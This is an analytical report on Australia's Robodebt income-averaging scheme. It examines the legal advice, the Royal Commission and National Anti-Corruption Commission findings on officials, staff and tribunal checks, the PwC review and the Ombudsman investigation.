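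DSS also had chances to discover what DHS was doing. On 1 February 2016 Withnell sent Kimber a briefing document in which DHS described ATO data as "the primary evidence rather than just a trigger". The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought that anyone who read it would have realised that DHS was averaging. Wilson's office returned a copy with her comments the same day, but she did not remember the document. That May, Kimber discussed with DHS an appeal about a debt based on averaging, and after that he could have had no doubt that DHS was using the method. There is no direct evidence that he raised it with Wilson.

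By late 2016 DHS's lawyers had begun to see the legal question as a litigation risk. A recipient was appealing against a debt of $2,495 calculated by income averaging, and in November a DHS lawyer recommended waiving the whole sum. Defending the case would have cost more than the debt, but the lawyer also pointed out that it could be the one in which "the PAYG process is raised".

### The two departments' advice in January 2017

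When the press took up the story, Barry Jackson, the acting DHS secretary, asked Golightly what authority there was for averaging. He had noticed that colleagues defended the practice by saying that DHS had always done it, and as a long-serving public servant he habitually questioned that defence. He first asked her on about 4 January 2017, and two days later asked again whether the authority was in the legislation or only in the guidelines. Golightly replied that averaging was "at least in the policy" and that the lawyers had started on the legislation, which was very complex.

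That evening Paul Menzies-McVey, the acting chief counsel, commissioned a paper on it as the legal division's top priority. He asked what the legal basis of averaging was for each type of payment, and whether DHS should be using its powers to get details from employers before relying on averages. This seems to have been the first time anyone had asked DHS's lawyers the whole question, six months after the first online release.

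The lawyers answered quickly, and Barnett had a draft by the morning of 10 January. Mark Gladman, the acting general counsel, told Lisa Carmody, the new acting chief counsel, that Barnett had done his best to come up with arguments but that they were "weak". Gladman suggested asking the Australian Government Solicitor (AGS) instead, and at 12:17 pm he sent Carmody a draft request for urgent advice from a senior AGS lawyer.

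DHS then halted the work. The Royal Commission found that Campbell, who had just returned from leave, had told officers to stop so that the Ombudsman would not learn that the scheme was unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated this allegation and found no corrupt conduct by Campbell. DHS's lawyers had told their acting chief that the arguments for averaging were weak and had proposed getting an outside opinion, but the department carried on without one.

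In new advice that month, a DSS lawyer approved averaging "as a last resort". Jordan's 2014 advice had considered DHS's proposal to base debts on smoothed income. The 2017 advice was about the narrower practice, abandoned by DHS in 2015, of averaging only when officials had no other way to find out what someone had earned. So even if the new advice had been right, it would not have covered most of the debts DHS was raising.

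The Royal Commission found that this advice was wrong, and that people had put pressure on the lawyer who gave it. DSS gave the Ombudsman both pieces of advice together, with an explanation that made them look consistent.

Neilson (2023) reports in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* that the DSS legal team sought advice again in September 2017 to justify averaging, when people were questioning whether it was lawful. The Royal Commission found that both departments' in-house legal teams were "compromised" and did not "uniformly display a professional ethos". That seems fair of the teams as a whole, but Jordan, Hertzberg, Pettit and Gladman had each given a warning that turned out to be justified. The officials who received their advice could decide not to pursue it, and often did.

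### The draft advice of 2018 and the Solicitor-General's opinion

In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave DSS a draft advice. It concluded that the Social Security Act did not allow the government to work out Newstart or Youth Allowance recipients' fortnightly income by averaging an amount from the ATO. This was the first opinion on the question from lawyers outside government, and it was much firmer than Jordan's. DSS did not ask the firm to finalise the draft, and averaging continued for more than a year.

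Officials who have only draft legal advice can tell themselves that the department has not yet received advice, and so has nothing to act on or disclose. The Royal Commission recommended that both departments finalise draft advice within three months or record their reasons for not doing so. Under that rule, someone at DSS would have had to explain in writing by November 2018 why the department did not want a final version.

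Renée Leon, who replaced Campbell as DHS secretary in late 2017, asked the chief counsel, Annette Musolino, several times in 2018 about complaints that the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission found that Musolino dishonestly overstated the arguments in the scheme's favour and relied on a legal principle she knew did not exist. It also found that she had kept quiet in 2017 because she expected senior executives would not want to hear that averaging was unlawful. In the commission's view, she misled Leon in 2018 because she feared her earlier silence would come to light. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not find that Musolino's conduct was corrupt.

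Leon was not a social security lawyer, and she depended on her chief counsel for an accurate account of how strong DHS's position was. An outside opinion would have let her check that account. DSS had had a draft of one since August, but the two departments had no reliable arrangement for sharing legal advice. The Royal Commission recommended changing the agreement between them to require that they consult each other on legal advice and disclose it.

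By September 2019 Deanna Amato was challenging her debt in the Federal Court, and the government needed an opinion it could rely on in litigation. The Solicitor-General, Stephen Donaghue, advised that averaged data could not establish a debt on its own, the same essential point Mason had made in 2014. His advice led the government to end the averaging about two months later.

Catherine Holmes, in her preface to the Royal Commission's report (reproduced by Self Employed Australia), found it "remarkable how little interest there seems to have been" in whether the scheme was legal. This is true of DHS, but several officers at DSS took a good deal of interest for five months before accepting an assurance that the problem had gone away.

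### What the two inquiries found

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made its most serious allegations in a sealed chapter, which it said recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution. The cases of six people went to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in April 2024 to take no action on any of them. An independent inspector then found that the anti-corruption commission's head, Paul Brereton, had committed "officer misconduct" by mishandling a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the referrals and decided in February 2025 that all six needed investigating.

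Deputy commissioner Kylie Kilgour led the investigation, and Brereton took no part in it, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026). Kilgour's team reviewed thousands of documents from the Royal Commission and took evidence from the six and 33 other witnesses in 35 days of private hearings. The investigation covered only particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018, and did not reopen the question of who was to blame for the scheme as a whole.

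Four of the six cases turned largely on how officials and ministers dealt with legal advice.

| Person | What the Royal Commission alleged | What the National Anti-Corruption Commission found |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | Helped word a Cabinet proposal that he knew left out averaging and DSS's legal advice | Serious corrupt conduct: he intentionally misled DSS officers in 2015 |
| Scott Morrison | Had received a warning about the law, and may have known that the proposal was misleading or dishonestly avoided asking | No corrupt conduct |
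| Kathryn Campbell | Knowingly took part in misleading Cabinet in 2015, and halted the request for legal advice in 2017 | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino | Dishonestly withheld advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |

The Royal Commission also alleged that Campbell had stopped consultants from delivering a written report in 2017. The other two people were Wilson and Halbert. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had corruptly misled the Ombudsman, and it cleared Halbert.

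Under the National Anti-Corruption Commission Act 2022, corrupt conduct includes conduct that could adversely affect a public official's honest or impartial performance of their duties, and conduct by an official that breaches public trust. A bad decision, or a failure to ask a sensible question, does not meet this test unless it was also dishonest or improper. The investigators had to be satisfied that the conduct more likely than not occurred, a standard known as the balance of probabilities. Following the approach in *Briginshaw v Briginshaw*, a 1938 High Court case, they also had to consider how serious the allegation was, and could not rely on weak or indirect evidence for a grave one.

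The case against Withnell was strong because it rested on a specific false statement. He admitted telling Kimber and McBride that the revised proposal would not use averaging, and McBride confirmed it. The edited draft from the same day showed that he had the description changed while the method stayed the same. The Royal Commission had concentrated on Cabinet being misled, whereas the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell had misled the DSS officers he spoke to. They were the officials best placed to stop the proposal, and Wilson's evidence shows that the assurance worked.

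The case against Morrison was harder to prove. The Royal Commission reasoned that he had read in February that the measure needed legislation, then took a proposal to Cabinet in March in which DHS stated that it needed none, and that he should have asked what had changed. It also rejected his evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice when customers did not respond. But the minute he signed did not use the word "averaging", and DHS told him on page 2 that it could do the work under existing arrangements. He had also told the two departments to sort out the legal issues together. A minister who then received an agreed document marked "no legislation required" could have assumed that they had done so, and failing to check would not in itself be corrupt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission observed that ministers on the committee had to trust the Cabinet process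 and the accuracy of the summary in front of them.

There is also reason to doubt the claim that Morrison wanted to avoid legislation. It comes from Wilson's memory of what Golightly told her, and Golightly could have been passing on Payne's wishes, or her own interpretation of them, rather than Morrison's.

Campbell had received the 22 January drafts from both before and after Withnell removed the references to averaging and legislation, so she could have noticed the change. But her reply was about the brief's tone and a mistyped date, and the final minute did include DSS's warning. By the time the Cabinet proposal reached her in March, Withnell's assurance had replaced the description of averaging. When investigators asked whether Golightly had told her that DSS no longer thought legislation was necessary, she said she did not recall. The evidence was insufficient to establish whether she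 had attended the Cabinet committee.

Musolino was on leave until 16 January 2017, when Gladman called the arguments weak. Her leave does not explain the rest of 2017, or what she told Leon the following year. But the allegation against her depended on her state of mind. Advice that is dishonest from a lawyer who knows her client's case is hopeless would be an honest mistake from one who is too optimistic about it.

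### Why nobody faced prosecution

Nettle had identified two possible offences: dishonestly influencing a public official, which carried up to five years in prison, and knowingly giving false or misleading information to a government body, which carried up to 12 months. To convict, a criminal court would need admissible evidence that proved the offence beyond reasonable doubt.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission decided that it did not have enough admissible evidence against either Withnell or Wilson. It had compelled witnesses to answer questions, which let it establish what had probably happened, but prosecutors cannot use the key admissions it obtained that way. Withnell's account of the meeting on 27 February is the clearest example. Without it, a jury would have had McBride's recollection of events more than ten years earlier, Britton's conflicting recollection, and a set of edited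 drafts.

It made no recommendations either, on the ground that the government had already put the Royal Commission's changes to the budget process into effect.

### The public service findings

The public service's own disciplinary process tested whether departmental heads had breached their duties, which they could do without being corrupt. Of the 97 breaches of the Code of Conduct found in 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission attributed 12 to Campbell and 13 to Leon.

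The findings against Leon, which concerned the later stages of the scheme, were that she had misrepresented DHS's legal position to the Ombudsman and had been too slow to tell the responsible minister about legal advice and to stop the averaging. Leon disputed them, saying that she had obtained the Solicitor-General's opinion as quickly as possible and had then acted to end the scheme. She has a point, since she was secretary when DHS got a definitive answer on whether the scheme was lawful, and her predecessor had run it for more than two years without one. But she had been asking about its lawfulness since 2018, and DHS kept raising debts by averaging while she waited.

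Campbell and Leon had both left the public service by the time of these findings, so they faced no demotion, fine or dismissal. The Royal Commission had already recommended changing the Public Service Act to make clear that the Public Service Commissioner could investigate former agency heads, and to allow a formal disciplinary declaration against people who had left.

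## Why did the staff checks that remained not stop the debts?

Throughout the scheme, DHS staff phoned recipients, read payslips, fixed errors the software had flagged and reconsidered debts when someone complained. To stop an averaged debt, they would have needed evidence of what the recipient had earned in each fortnight or a way to get it, the power to cancel the debt, time to investigate, and instructions that allowed them to question the averaging. Many staff had some of these, but few, if any, seem to have had all four.

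### Officers who averaged by hand

From July 2015 until the OCI replaced it in 2016, DHS mainly used the version that Services Australia lists as the PAYG Manual Intervention Process. An officer handled each case, and recipients had a phone number to call. The officer could use the fortnightly figures if a recipient sent in payslips, but raised a debt from the averaged ATO total if the recipient did not reply.

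These officers could read the file and talk to the recipient, and the law still allowed DHS to demand payroll records from employers. But DHS no longer used that power to calculate these debts, so officers got no new evidence beyond what the recipient could provide. According to "Craig Simpson", managers also counted the debts each officer raised.

In 2015, a year before automation, DHS stopped having staff search for other evidence before averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission contrasts the older practice of averaging as a last resort with the later OCI, under which nobody did this search either. Automation made averaging much cheaper and faster, but a large enough office of people following the 2015 rules would have raised much the same debts.

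Even with better instructions, officers would have needed far more time. Right to Know, a freedom-of-information website, has published figures from a later review of debts involving income apportionment. Staff on that review reported spending an average of 1 hour 9 minutes investigating each debt and 3 hours 41 minutes recalculating it. Those debts had their own complications, so the comparison with Robodebt is rough. But at 4 hours 50 minutes each, checking the 20,000 notifications that DHS was sending every week by late 2016 would have required about 2,500 full-time officers, or fewer if many cases needed no recalculation.

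### Which cases reached an officer under the OCI

On 8 January 2017, Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary responsible for the OCI, wrote to colleagues that she understood the system would calculate a debt automatically only if the recipient had accepted the ATO's details or had not engaged at all.

Those two exceptions covered most people. In the 2015 pilot, about four-fifths of cases ended in one or the other. The officers therefore mostly saw recipients who had realised the yearly total was not enough, found the right screen and entered figures that the software rejected. Someone who had confirmed a correct yearly total, or had never received the letter, would not normally reach an officer until after the debt notice.

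Some managers thought a recipient's silence justified raising a debt. Mark Withnell, who had overseen the rollout until late 2016, wrote in January 2017 that a person who failed to respond was "technically breaking the law", which would entitle DHS to act. He added in brackets that someone "should check with Legals". DHS's letters did not invoke any legal power to demand an answer, so ignoring one probably broke no law.

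Staff could also have found errors when recipients phoned. Asking a caller when they had worked for the employer would often have shown that a full-year average was wrong. DHS instead told compliance officers to direct callers to the website. Some staff did take details over the phone, as they eventually did for Mr R, but DHS had designed the OCI assuming that few people would get this help.

### The manual check and the pause of early 2017

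In early 2017 DHS added a manual check, in which an officer could catch several of the errors the whistleblower had listed that January, such as an employer counted twice under two names.

Averaging was harder to catch because the arithmetic was correct. The worker in the earlier example earned $20,800 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second. An officer checking the debt would find one employer, correctly named, and a total that matched the ATO's record. The officer would also find that $20,800 divided by 26 fortnights is $800. To find the mistake, the officer would have had to check when the worker earned the money, and that information was often not on file. In the later review published by Right to Know, staff found that 333 debts involved income apportionment, and that only 63 of them had enough evidence on record to be recalculated.

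Tenille Collins's decision in December 2016 to switch off automatic debts for people who did not reply probably protected more people for a while, because they had nothing to dispute or repay as long as DHS held back their averaged debts. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says DHS also paused the OCI in January 2017 to fix problems with it. The pause cannot have been complete, because the Parliament of Australia reports that a Senate committee counted about 20,000 letters a week between November 2016 and March 2017.

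DHS went back to averaging these people's income in August 2017. Whatever manual checking officers were still doing by then did not prevent it.

### The redesigned versions of 2017 and 2018

DHS renamed the system Employment Income Confirmation in February 2017. Eighteen months later, the National Social Security Rights Network, a body representing welfare rights services, was still explaining the name to recipients. In its factsheet *Department of Human Services Employment Income Confirmation process* (2018), the network told them that DHS used to call the process the Online Compliance Intervention, also known as "robodebt".

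Under the new version, people who disputed part of an assessment could reach a compliance officer more easily, but most other DHS staff still could not work on the cases. In the instructions reproduced in Right to Know's *LEX45328*, DHS told staff in its service centres and call centres to refer customers online where possible, and to send anyone having difficulty to the compliance division's phone line. These staff could help someone register for an online account, but they "must not process activities" in the scheme. A service centre worker who saw that a debt was plainly wrong could therefore only refer the person elsewhere, not correct it.

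The last version, Check and Update Past Income, applied to people whose first letters went out from 1 October 2018. Anyone sent an earlier letter stayed on the previous system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in *Centrelink’s Automated Debt Raising* that DHS had drawn on user testing, complaints and outside advice to design the new version. The Ombudsman considered both the online and manual procedures fairer and easier to use than before.

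DHS had also published guidance on using its legal powers to help recipients who could not get income records themselves, and was covering this in staff training. This was the most valuable change for accuracy, because an officer could again ask an employer for payroll records. Ms H, whose old employer had changed hands several times, needed this help in 2016 and did not get it. But recipients still had to receive the letter, reply to it and explain that they could not get the records. The guidance would have done little for Deanna Amato, whose letters all went to an old address.

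DHS still fell back on averaging when people did not reply. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Services Australia's Income Compliance Report*, the Ombudsman's office was still recommending in 2019 that DHS tell customers more clearly how it used averaged ATO data to raise debts. Clearer messages could prompt more people to send payslips, but they gave officers no new grounds for refusing to average the income of those who didn't.

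The ATO was in a stronger position than DHS's own staff because it supplied the data. In July 2017 Tyson Fawcett, a senior director in the ATO's data group, asked DHS for an assurance about how it would use the data in any future bulk compliance work. Macdonald quotes the email, in which Fawcett asked for an urgent discussion by the following week at the latest and wrote that otherwise DHS should "cease and desist" from using the data until it had given the assurance. The next month, DHS resumed averaging for people who had not replied, and it kept using ATO data until November 2019.

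### What internal reviewers had to work with

Authorised review officers had more power over individual debts than anyone else who dealt with recipients. They could change a debt or set it aside, and in the 2015 pilot they did so in seven of the first eight appeals they finished. But to tell what was wrong with a debt, they first had to understand how DHS had arrived at it.

Luke Baker was an authorised review officer from 2014 to 2017. In evidence reported by Bannister, he said that the debt team used to send an explanation of each debt, but that under Robodebt this was missing. He could find "no rationale" for the debts, and said the premise behind them seemed "bizarre or magical". According to Baker, DHS gave staff no training in how to review decisions made by averaging. In 2015, it told them that the new system would recover billions of dollars.

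Without an explanation, a reviewer had to work backwards from the amount. They might divide the ATO total by the number of fortnights, apply the income test and arrive at the same debt as the system. This would confirm only that the software had worked as designed. To find out whether the recipient owed the money, the reviewer would have to ignore the average and look for actual fortnightly earnings, and someone with no training in the new system might not realise this.

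Baker evidently realised that something was wrong and told managers so. InDaily reports that he compared the scheme to the emperor's new clothes. He could change the debts that came to him but had no authority over the rule that produced them, so the next recipient's income would go through the same calculation.

Elizabeth Bundy, who ran DHS's internal reviews in 2017, also gave evidence. The New Daily (2023) reported that she agreed averaging could produce inaccurate debts, but described a view within DHS that the department could rely on tax office data when it could not contact the employer. Angus Scott, a barrister assisting the Royal Commission, put it to her that she must have known in 2017 that a lawful decision needed evidence to support it.

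The view Bundy described resembles the old last-resort rule. It has some appeal when an officer has tried to contact an employer and found that the business has closed, but in most Robodebt cases no officer had tried. To apply the rule properly, a reviewer would have had to contact the employer first. Otherwise the reviewer would be accepting the ATO's figure because nobody had looked for a better one.

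### How many people asked for a review

According to figures shown to the Royal Commission, there were 6,654 appeals in 2016 out of 182,515 matters, or about 3.6 per cent.

The total must include more than OCI debts, because DHS sent OCI debt notices to only 126,571 people that year. The other 56,000 or so matters might include cases that officers handled in the first half of 2016, or reviews that ended without a debt. If the total includes people with no debt, 3.6 per cent understates how often people with debts appealed. But even if every appeal concerned an OCI debt, the rate would be only about 5.3 per cent. Some recipients who got debts late in 2016 will not have appealed until 2017.

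Reviews that start only when someone complains cannot correct more debts than there are complaints. The table shows this limit for the 2016 figures, if we generously assume that every appeal concerned a wrong debt and succeeded.

| Share of matters with a wrong debt (hypothetical) | Number of wrong debts | Most that appeals could correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | About 18,250 | 36 per cent |
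| 25 per cent | About 45,600 | 15 per cent |
| 50 per cent | About 91,300 | 7 per cent |

DHS could have raised these limits only by getting more people to appeal or by having someone check debts that nobody had disputed, not by having better reviewers.

Many recipients did not know about their debt or could not see what was wrong with it, and those without payslips might expect to lose an appeal. The Royal Commission recommended that Services Australia generally not recover a debt while someone is disputing it, and that it give people ample opportunity to challenge a debt before referring it for recovery. These changes would help people who know they have a debt and doubt it.

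DHS's overall results did not look alarming either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that in about 20 per cent of cases DHS contacted a customer and then raised no debt, much the same as in its old manual reviews. Critics had called this figure an error rate, but the Ombudsman said that was incorrect. The objection was reasonable, because DHS had not raised debts against these people.

But the similarity is odd. Officers used to review only the highest-risk discrepancies, while DHS put all the remaining ones through the OCI. DHS had less reason to suspect the people in this second group, so one would expect a larger share of them to owe nothing. A likely explanation is that some of them did owe nothing but had not replied, and the system averaged their income to calculate a debt that an officer's inquiries would have ruled out.

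### The PwC review of 2017

On 21 January 2017 Golightly told colleagues she was not sure she wanted to "scare the horses" by seeking external legal advice. Two days later Annette Musolino, the chief counsel, recommended a legal review of the whole process if DHS wanted assurance, and Golightly in effect turned this down. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thinks her decision is the most likely reason DHS never got the outside advice its lawyers had proposed earlier that month.

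DHS brought in management consultants the following week. On 31 January Kathryn Campbell, the DHS secretary, rang Terry Weber, a senior partner at PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). She said she was concerned about the scheme's targets and thought an external organisation should review its processes. Evidence collected by the National Anti-Corruption Commission indicates that the review began with this call, although The New Daily (2023) reported that Alan Tudge, the minister, had commissioned it.

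Jason McNamara, who managed PwC's engagement for DHS, set the scope of its work with help from a colleague, Kristen Foster. PwC removed references to debt from its proposal at Foster's request. Shane West, the PwC partner leading the work, later explained that DHS wanted to leave out debt collection and concentrate on how it decided whether a discrepancy came from an overpayment.

On that description, averaging should have been central to the review. Yet PwC's job did not include examining whether averaging produced accurate debts, or what happened when DHS used it more. PwC planned to ask about the legal basis for DHS's compliance rules but did not answer that question in the main conclusions of its draft report. Campbell wrote on the brief for a 9 February meeting that the review "needs to look at human errors we are seeing".

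By March, DHS wanted PwC to help it recover more money. McNamara told Foster that Golightly wanted ways to "increase revenue while minimising outlays in the next weeks", and that the pressure came from Campbell or the minister. West wrote to Weber that DHS expected to fall well short of its savings targets and seemed "desperate to stem the bleeding".

PwC worked with DHS staff on new criteria for choosing the people most likely to have a debt. This brought back some of the selectiveness of the old system and may have spared some people a letter. But a case could score highly simply because averaging was likely to produce a debt, so better selection did not test whether the debts were real.

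Golightly also repeatedly asked PwC to change its slides for the minister. She asked the consultants to state clearly, if they agreed, that working online was still the right approach, and Weber agreed to add this. On 28 April West questioned how far PwC was "selling the message of Malisa in particular" and how far it was presenting its own views. He also worried that DHS would not do what was needed to change how the compliance programme worked. PwC gave the presentation to Campbell and Tudge's chief of staff in April, and to Tudge on 22 May.

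### The report that PwC never delivered

PwC's contract also required a written report. By 30 May, PwC had a 106-page draft, which West called the "non-report" because DHS had insisted on the title "Integrity Modernisation Implementation Strategy". A minister later told Parliament that the draft was about 93 pages long, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions without notice on the Royal Commission into Robodebt*. PwC staff circulated two versions on 30 May, which may explain the difference.

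PwC finished the report but did not send it, and neither side kept a written record of why. On 5 June Foster asked for the final invoice. DHS paid $939,244.90, including tax. After the Royal Commission reported in 2023, PwC said it would repay the money in full, according to Crikey (2023).

The Royal Commission concluded that Campbell had stopped the report because its details would damage DHS's reputation and her own. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found it more likely that Golightly had made the decision without her. Golightly supervised the work day to day, was responsible for the contract and had repeatedly tried to shape the results. Campbell swore that she had no part in the decision and did not know PwC was writing a report as well as the slides.

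McNamara thought either of them could have given the order. He said both were worried about leaks and freedom-of-information requests, and that the slides were safer because they went with a Cabinet submission. The finding against Golightly relies heavily on her role and her behaviour in other matters, and she died before anyone could ask her about it. The finding is a reasonable view of who probably made the decision, but the evidence is not conclusive.

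The two inquiries also disagreed about how much the report would have revealed. The Royal Commission said it was far more extensive and critical than the slides, and showed that the OCI had failed and was producing a significant share of inaccurate debts. McNamara, who had read both, said the report was no harsher and just had "more words", and the National Anti-Corruption Commission agreed that it was no more damning in substance. If they were right, Tudge and Campbell had already heard the main criticisms in May, three months before DHS resumed averaging for people who did not reply.

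A leaked report might have increased public pressure on the government, but it would have been less likely to persuade DHS to stop averaging. In the draft, PwC wrote that the "overall intent" of the measures was sound but that DHS needed to redesign how it carried them out. PwC advised that DHS could meanwhile improve the current system step by step and continue the reviews.

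## Why did tribunals and watchdogs not stop the scheme sooner?

On 8 March 2017, while PwC was still working on its review, Terry Carney, a law professor and member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), ruled that the averaging was unlawful. He set aside a Robodebt because averaged PAYG data could not prove that Centrelink had overpaid the person. He directed DHS to recalculate the debt without averaging, using fortnightly pay records that it had the legal power to demand.

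Carney had given DHS a chance to defend averaging. He used a power under the tribunal's legislation to require it to answer specific questions of law, and invited it to the hearing. DHS did not attend. In its written submissions, it left two of his questions unanswered and did not discuss whether averaging was lawful. Its lawyers then decided they had no grounds to challenge his ruling.

In the speech *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, Kyrou (2024), the judge who then led the AAT, describes this exchange and counts 431 similar decisions between 2016 and 2022. In all of them, members doubted that averaged income could prove what a person had earned, and in some they held that the debts were unlawful. In about 114 others, members accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case. Bill Shorten, the minister who answered questions about the scheme in Parliament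 after the Royal Commission, put the number of adverse cases at 424 in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

On Kyrou's figures, tribunal members who considered averaging rejected or doubted it about four times in five. But the tribunal could only decide the cases that people brought to it, and 431 decisions is roughly one for every thousand of the 433,000 people against whom the government had unlawfully asserted debts.

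### Why the rulings changed nothing for anyone else

The AAT heard welfare appeals in two tiers. In the first tier, a member questioned the recipient in private, usually without anyone from DHS present, and the tribunal did not publish the decision. In the second tier, both sides had to take part and the tribunal usually published its reasons. Neither tier's decisions bound later members as a court's decisions bind lower courts, but journalists, lawyers and other recipients could have read a published second-tier ruling against averaging.

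When a recipient won at the first tier, only the government had a reason to appeal to the second, and it never pursued an appeal to the end. In a case decided on 4 May 2018, a DHS lawyer advised against continuing the appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole approach. DSS discontinued the appeal.

In AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018), published the month before that case, Carney wrote that Centrelink appeared to have a deliberate policy of not appealing. He thought the AAT's first tier had generally worked for people with the stamina to reach it, but that closed hearings and unpublished decisions had led to "justice being administered in secret". He also blamed the AAT's leaders, who could have published important decisions with the names removed.

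A more generous explanation for DHS's conduct is that it wanted to spare recipients a second hearing. The Royal Commission thought people were entitled to be cynical about this, according to the summary of its report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The lawyer who wrote the May 2018 advice does not seem to have been mainly concerned with sparing recipients. DHS could also have respected a recipient's wish to be left alone and still asked a court or the Solicitor-General whether the method was lawful.

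DHS justified continuing the scheme by pointing out that AAT members did not all agree about averaging. This was true, but DHS helped prolong the disagreement by not telling members about the earlier rulings against averaging or that it had chosen not to appeal them. As a government litigant, it had a duty to help the tribunal reach the right decision. A member hearing a case in 2018 might not have known that colleagues had already rejected the same calculation many times.

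The rulings did not circulate widely inside DHS either. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran its internal reviews, admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read Carney's March 2017 decision (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). She could not have been expected to read all of the tribunal's roughly 13,000 decisions a year, but DHS had a list of AAT cases about the online system. The version she sent to Annette Musolino, the chief counsel, on 18 May 2017 included Carney's decision, with a note that there were no grounds for appeal.

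At least one later ruling by Carney did reach the head of DHS, Renée Leon, when Musolino told her about it in February 2018. Leon asked, "Did we make an error?" Musolino replied that DHS had not, because it had based its decision on the information it had at the time, an argument Carney had rejected.

Another body, the Administrative Review Council, might have noticed the pattern. Its job was to monitor how federal agencies made decisions and how people could challenge them, but the government stopped funding it in the 2015–16 Budget, which also introduced Robodebt. Kyrou thinks the council would probably have publicly recommended ending the scheme. That assumes someone would have told the council about unpublished decisions, though the Royal Commission considered that the council could have monitored them.

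Kyrou's speech was about a bill to replace the AAT with the Administrative Review Tribunal. The bill would require the new tribunal to publish decisions that involved significant conclusions of law. It would also let the tribunal compel an agency to attend a hearing and send an important question to a senior panel. Kyrou believed that with these rules the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017, but he accepted that a department could still avoid a ruling by offering to settle.

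### What the Ombudsman's office asked for

The Commonwealth Ombudsman could investigate the scheme as a whole without waiting for an appeal, and could require departments to produce documents. Richard Glenn was acting Ombudsman from January to April 2017, and the Royal Commission called his investigation one of the best opportunities anyone had to end Robodebt.

On 16 January Glenn's staff met officials from both departments. The DSS group included Serena Wilson, the deputy secretary responsible for social security; Catherine Halbert; and Emma Kate McGuirk, who by then worked on policy at DSS. DSS knew the investigation would cover whether the scheme was lawful. None of the three mentioned the 2014 advice that averaging was probably unlawful, though the Royal Commission found that they all knew about the advice and knew DHS was averaging.

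In a note of the meeting quoted by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a DHS officer wrote that the Ombudsman's staff had told DSS they were "comfortable with the policy position" and would focus on how DHS had put it into practice. The officer was reporting this second-hand and had an interest in a narrow investigation. If the note is accurate, the Ombudsman's office had set aside the most important question before it had seen any legal advice on averaging.

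DSS began seeking more favourable advice the same day. McGuirk rang Anne Pulford, the DSS lawyer who had been involved in the 2014 advice, and, according to Pulford, conveyed that the department needed some legal justification for averaging. By 3:46 pm Pulford had told her supervisor that "we can make an argument to support the position discussed". She sent the written advice on 24 January, five days after DSS staff had written in notes for their secretary, Finn Pratt, that senior staff were "comfortable that the current process is lawful and clear".

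Wilson later said she had asked for the advice because she was uncertain, and somewhat concerned, after DHS told her on 15 January that it was averaging "as a last resort". But even if she was only uncertain, she could have given both the old advice and her new request to the Ombudsman's investigators, who were asking about the same issue.

On 24 January, Jason Ryman of DHS sent the Ombudsman's investigators several pieces of legal advice about the online process. They replied that the advice assumed a person was making each decision and that none of it dealt with a fully automated process. DHS also had two more recent pieces of internal advice on averaging, including Lisa Carmody's draft. The Royal Commission found that Musolino knew the Ombudsman's request covered both and did nothing to make sure DHS produced them.

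### DHS and the chance to "co-write" the report

On 30 January Glenn's office sent DHS an outline of its report, with initial observations and recommendations, and invited comments. Sharing an outline is a sensible way to catch factual mistakes, but Michael Robinson, the DHS manager who dealt with the Ombudsman, told colleagues that DHS had "a great opportunity to effectively co-write the report", because the Ombudsman's staff were short of time and could copy and paste whatever wording DHS supplied.

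Jonathan Hutson, a senior DHS official, wrote on 2 February that the aim was to reduce the Ombudsman's areas of concern and "take out problem areas", particularly "the sections on accuracy and fairness". He objected even to words such as "improve" and "clarify" because they suggested a fault in the system. Malisa Golightly agreed that DHS had to challenge the outline strongly, and complained that the investigators had relied on newspapers instead of evidence. According to Ryman, a meeting on DHS's response ran into the early hours of the next morning.

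Hutson's list of things to remove began with accuracy and fairness, the two subjects recipients were complaining about most. Some of DHS's corrections may have been justified, since an outline written within weeks is bound to contain errors. But the Royal Commission found that DHS officers treated the process as a negotiation over what the report should say, and it found no evidence that anyone in the Ombudsman's office had corrected this view.

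### What DSS withheld

On 19 February Louise MacLeod, an acting senior assistant Ombudsman, asked DSS directly for its legal advice on averaging. Pulford told Robert Hurman, the DSS officer handling the request, that the request covered both the 2014 advice and her new advice. Hurman asked her to explain why the two "appear different but don't contradict each other", and on 23 February he drafted a reply attaching both pieces of advice.

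Halbert's assistant sent Wilson a version of the 2017 advice. DSS left the 2014 advice out of its reply to the Ombudsman. The officials who had worked on the draft said they could not remember why it was left out. Wilson said she or Halbert might have decided to omit it, and the Royal Commission concluded that Wilson had.

The omission might have worked if DHS had not separately given the investigators the minute that Scott Morrison signed in February 2015, in which DHS reported DSS's view that the measure needed new legislation. On 24 February MacLeod asked DSS to explain this. DSS replied on 1 March with a single document combining the two pieces of advice, and a covering explanation. In it, DSS told the Ombudsman that:

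- DHS had changed how it proposed to use averaging after DSS raised concerns in 2015;
- because of that change, DSS no longer thought the scheme needed legislation;
- the 2014 advice was about a different proposal from the one DHS had carried out.

The Royal Commission found all three statements false. DSS also withheld the instructions its lawyers had received in 2014. The instructions described the proposal the lawyers were advising on, so an investigator could have compared that proposal with the OCI and seen that the method was the same.

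### The finding against Wilson and the finding on Halbert

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman, but found no corrupt conduct by Halbert. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reported in April 2026 that the Royal Commission's sealed chapter, which contained the original allegations against Wilson and Halbert, had become public.

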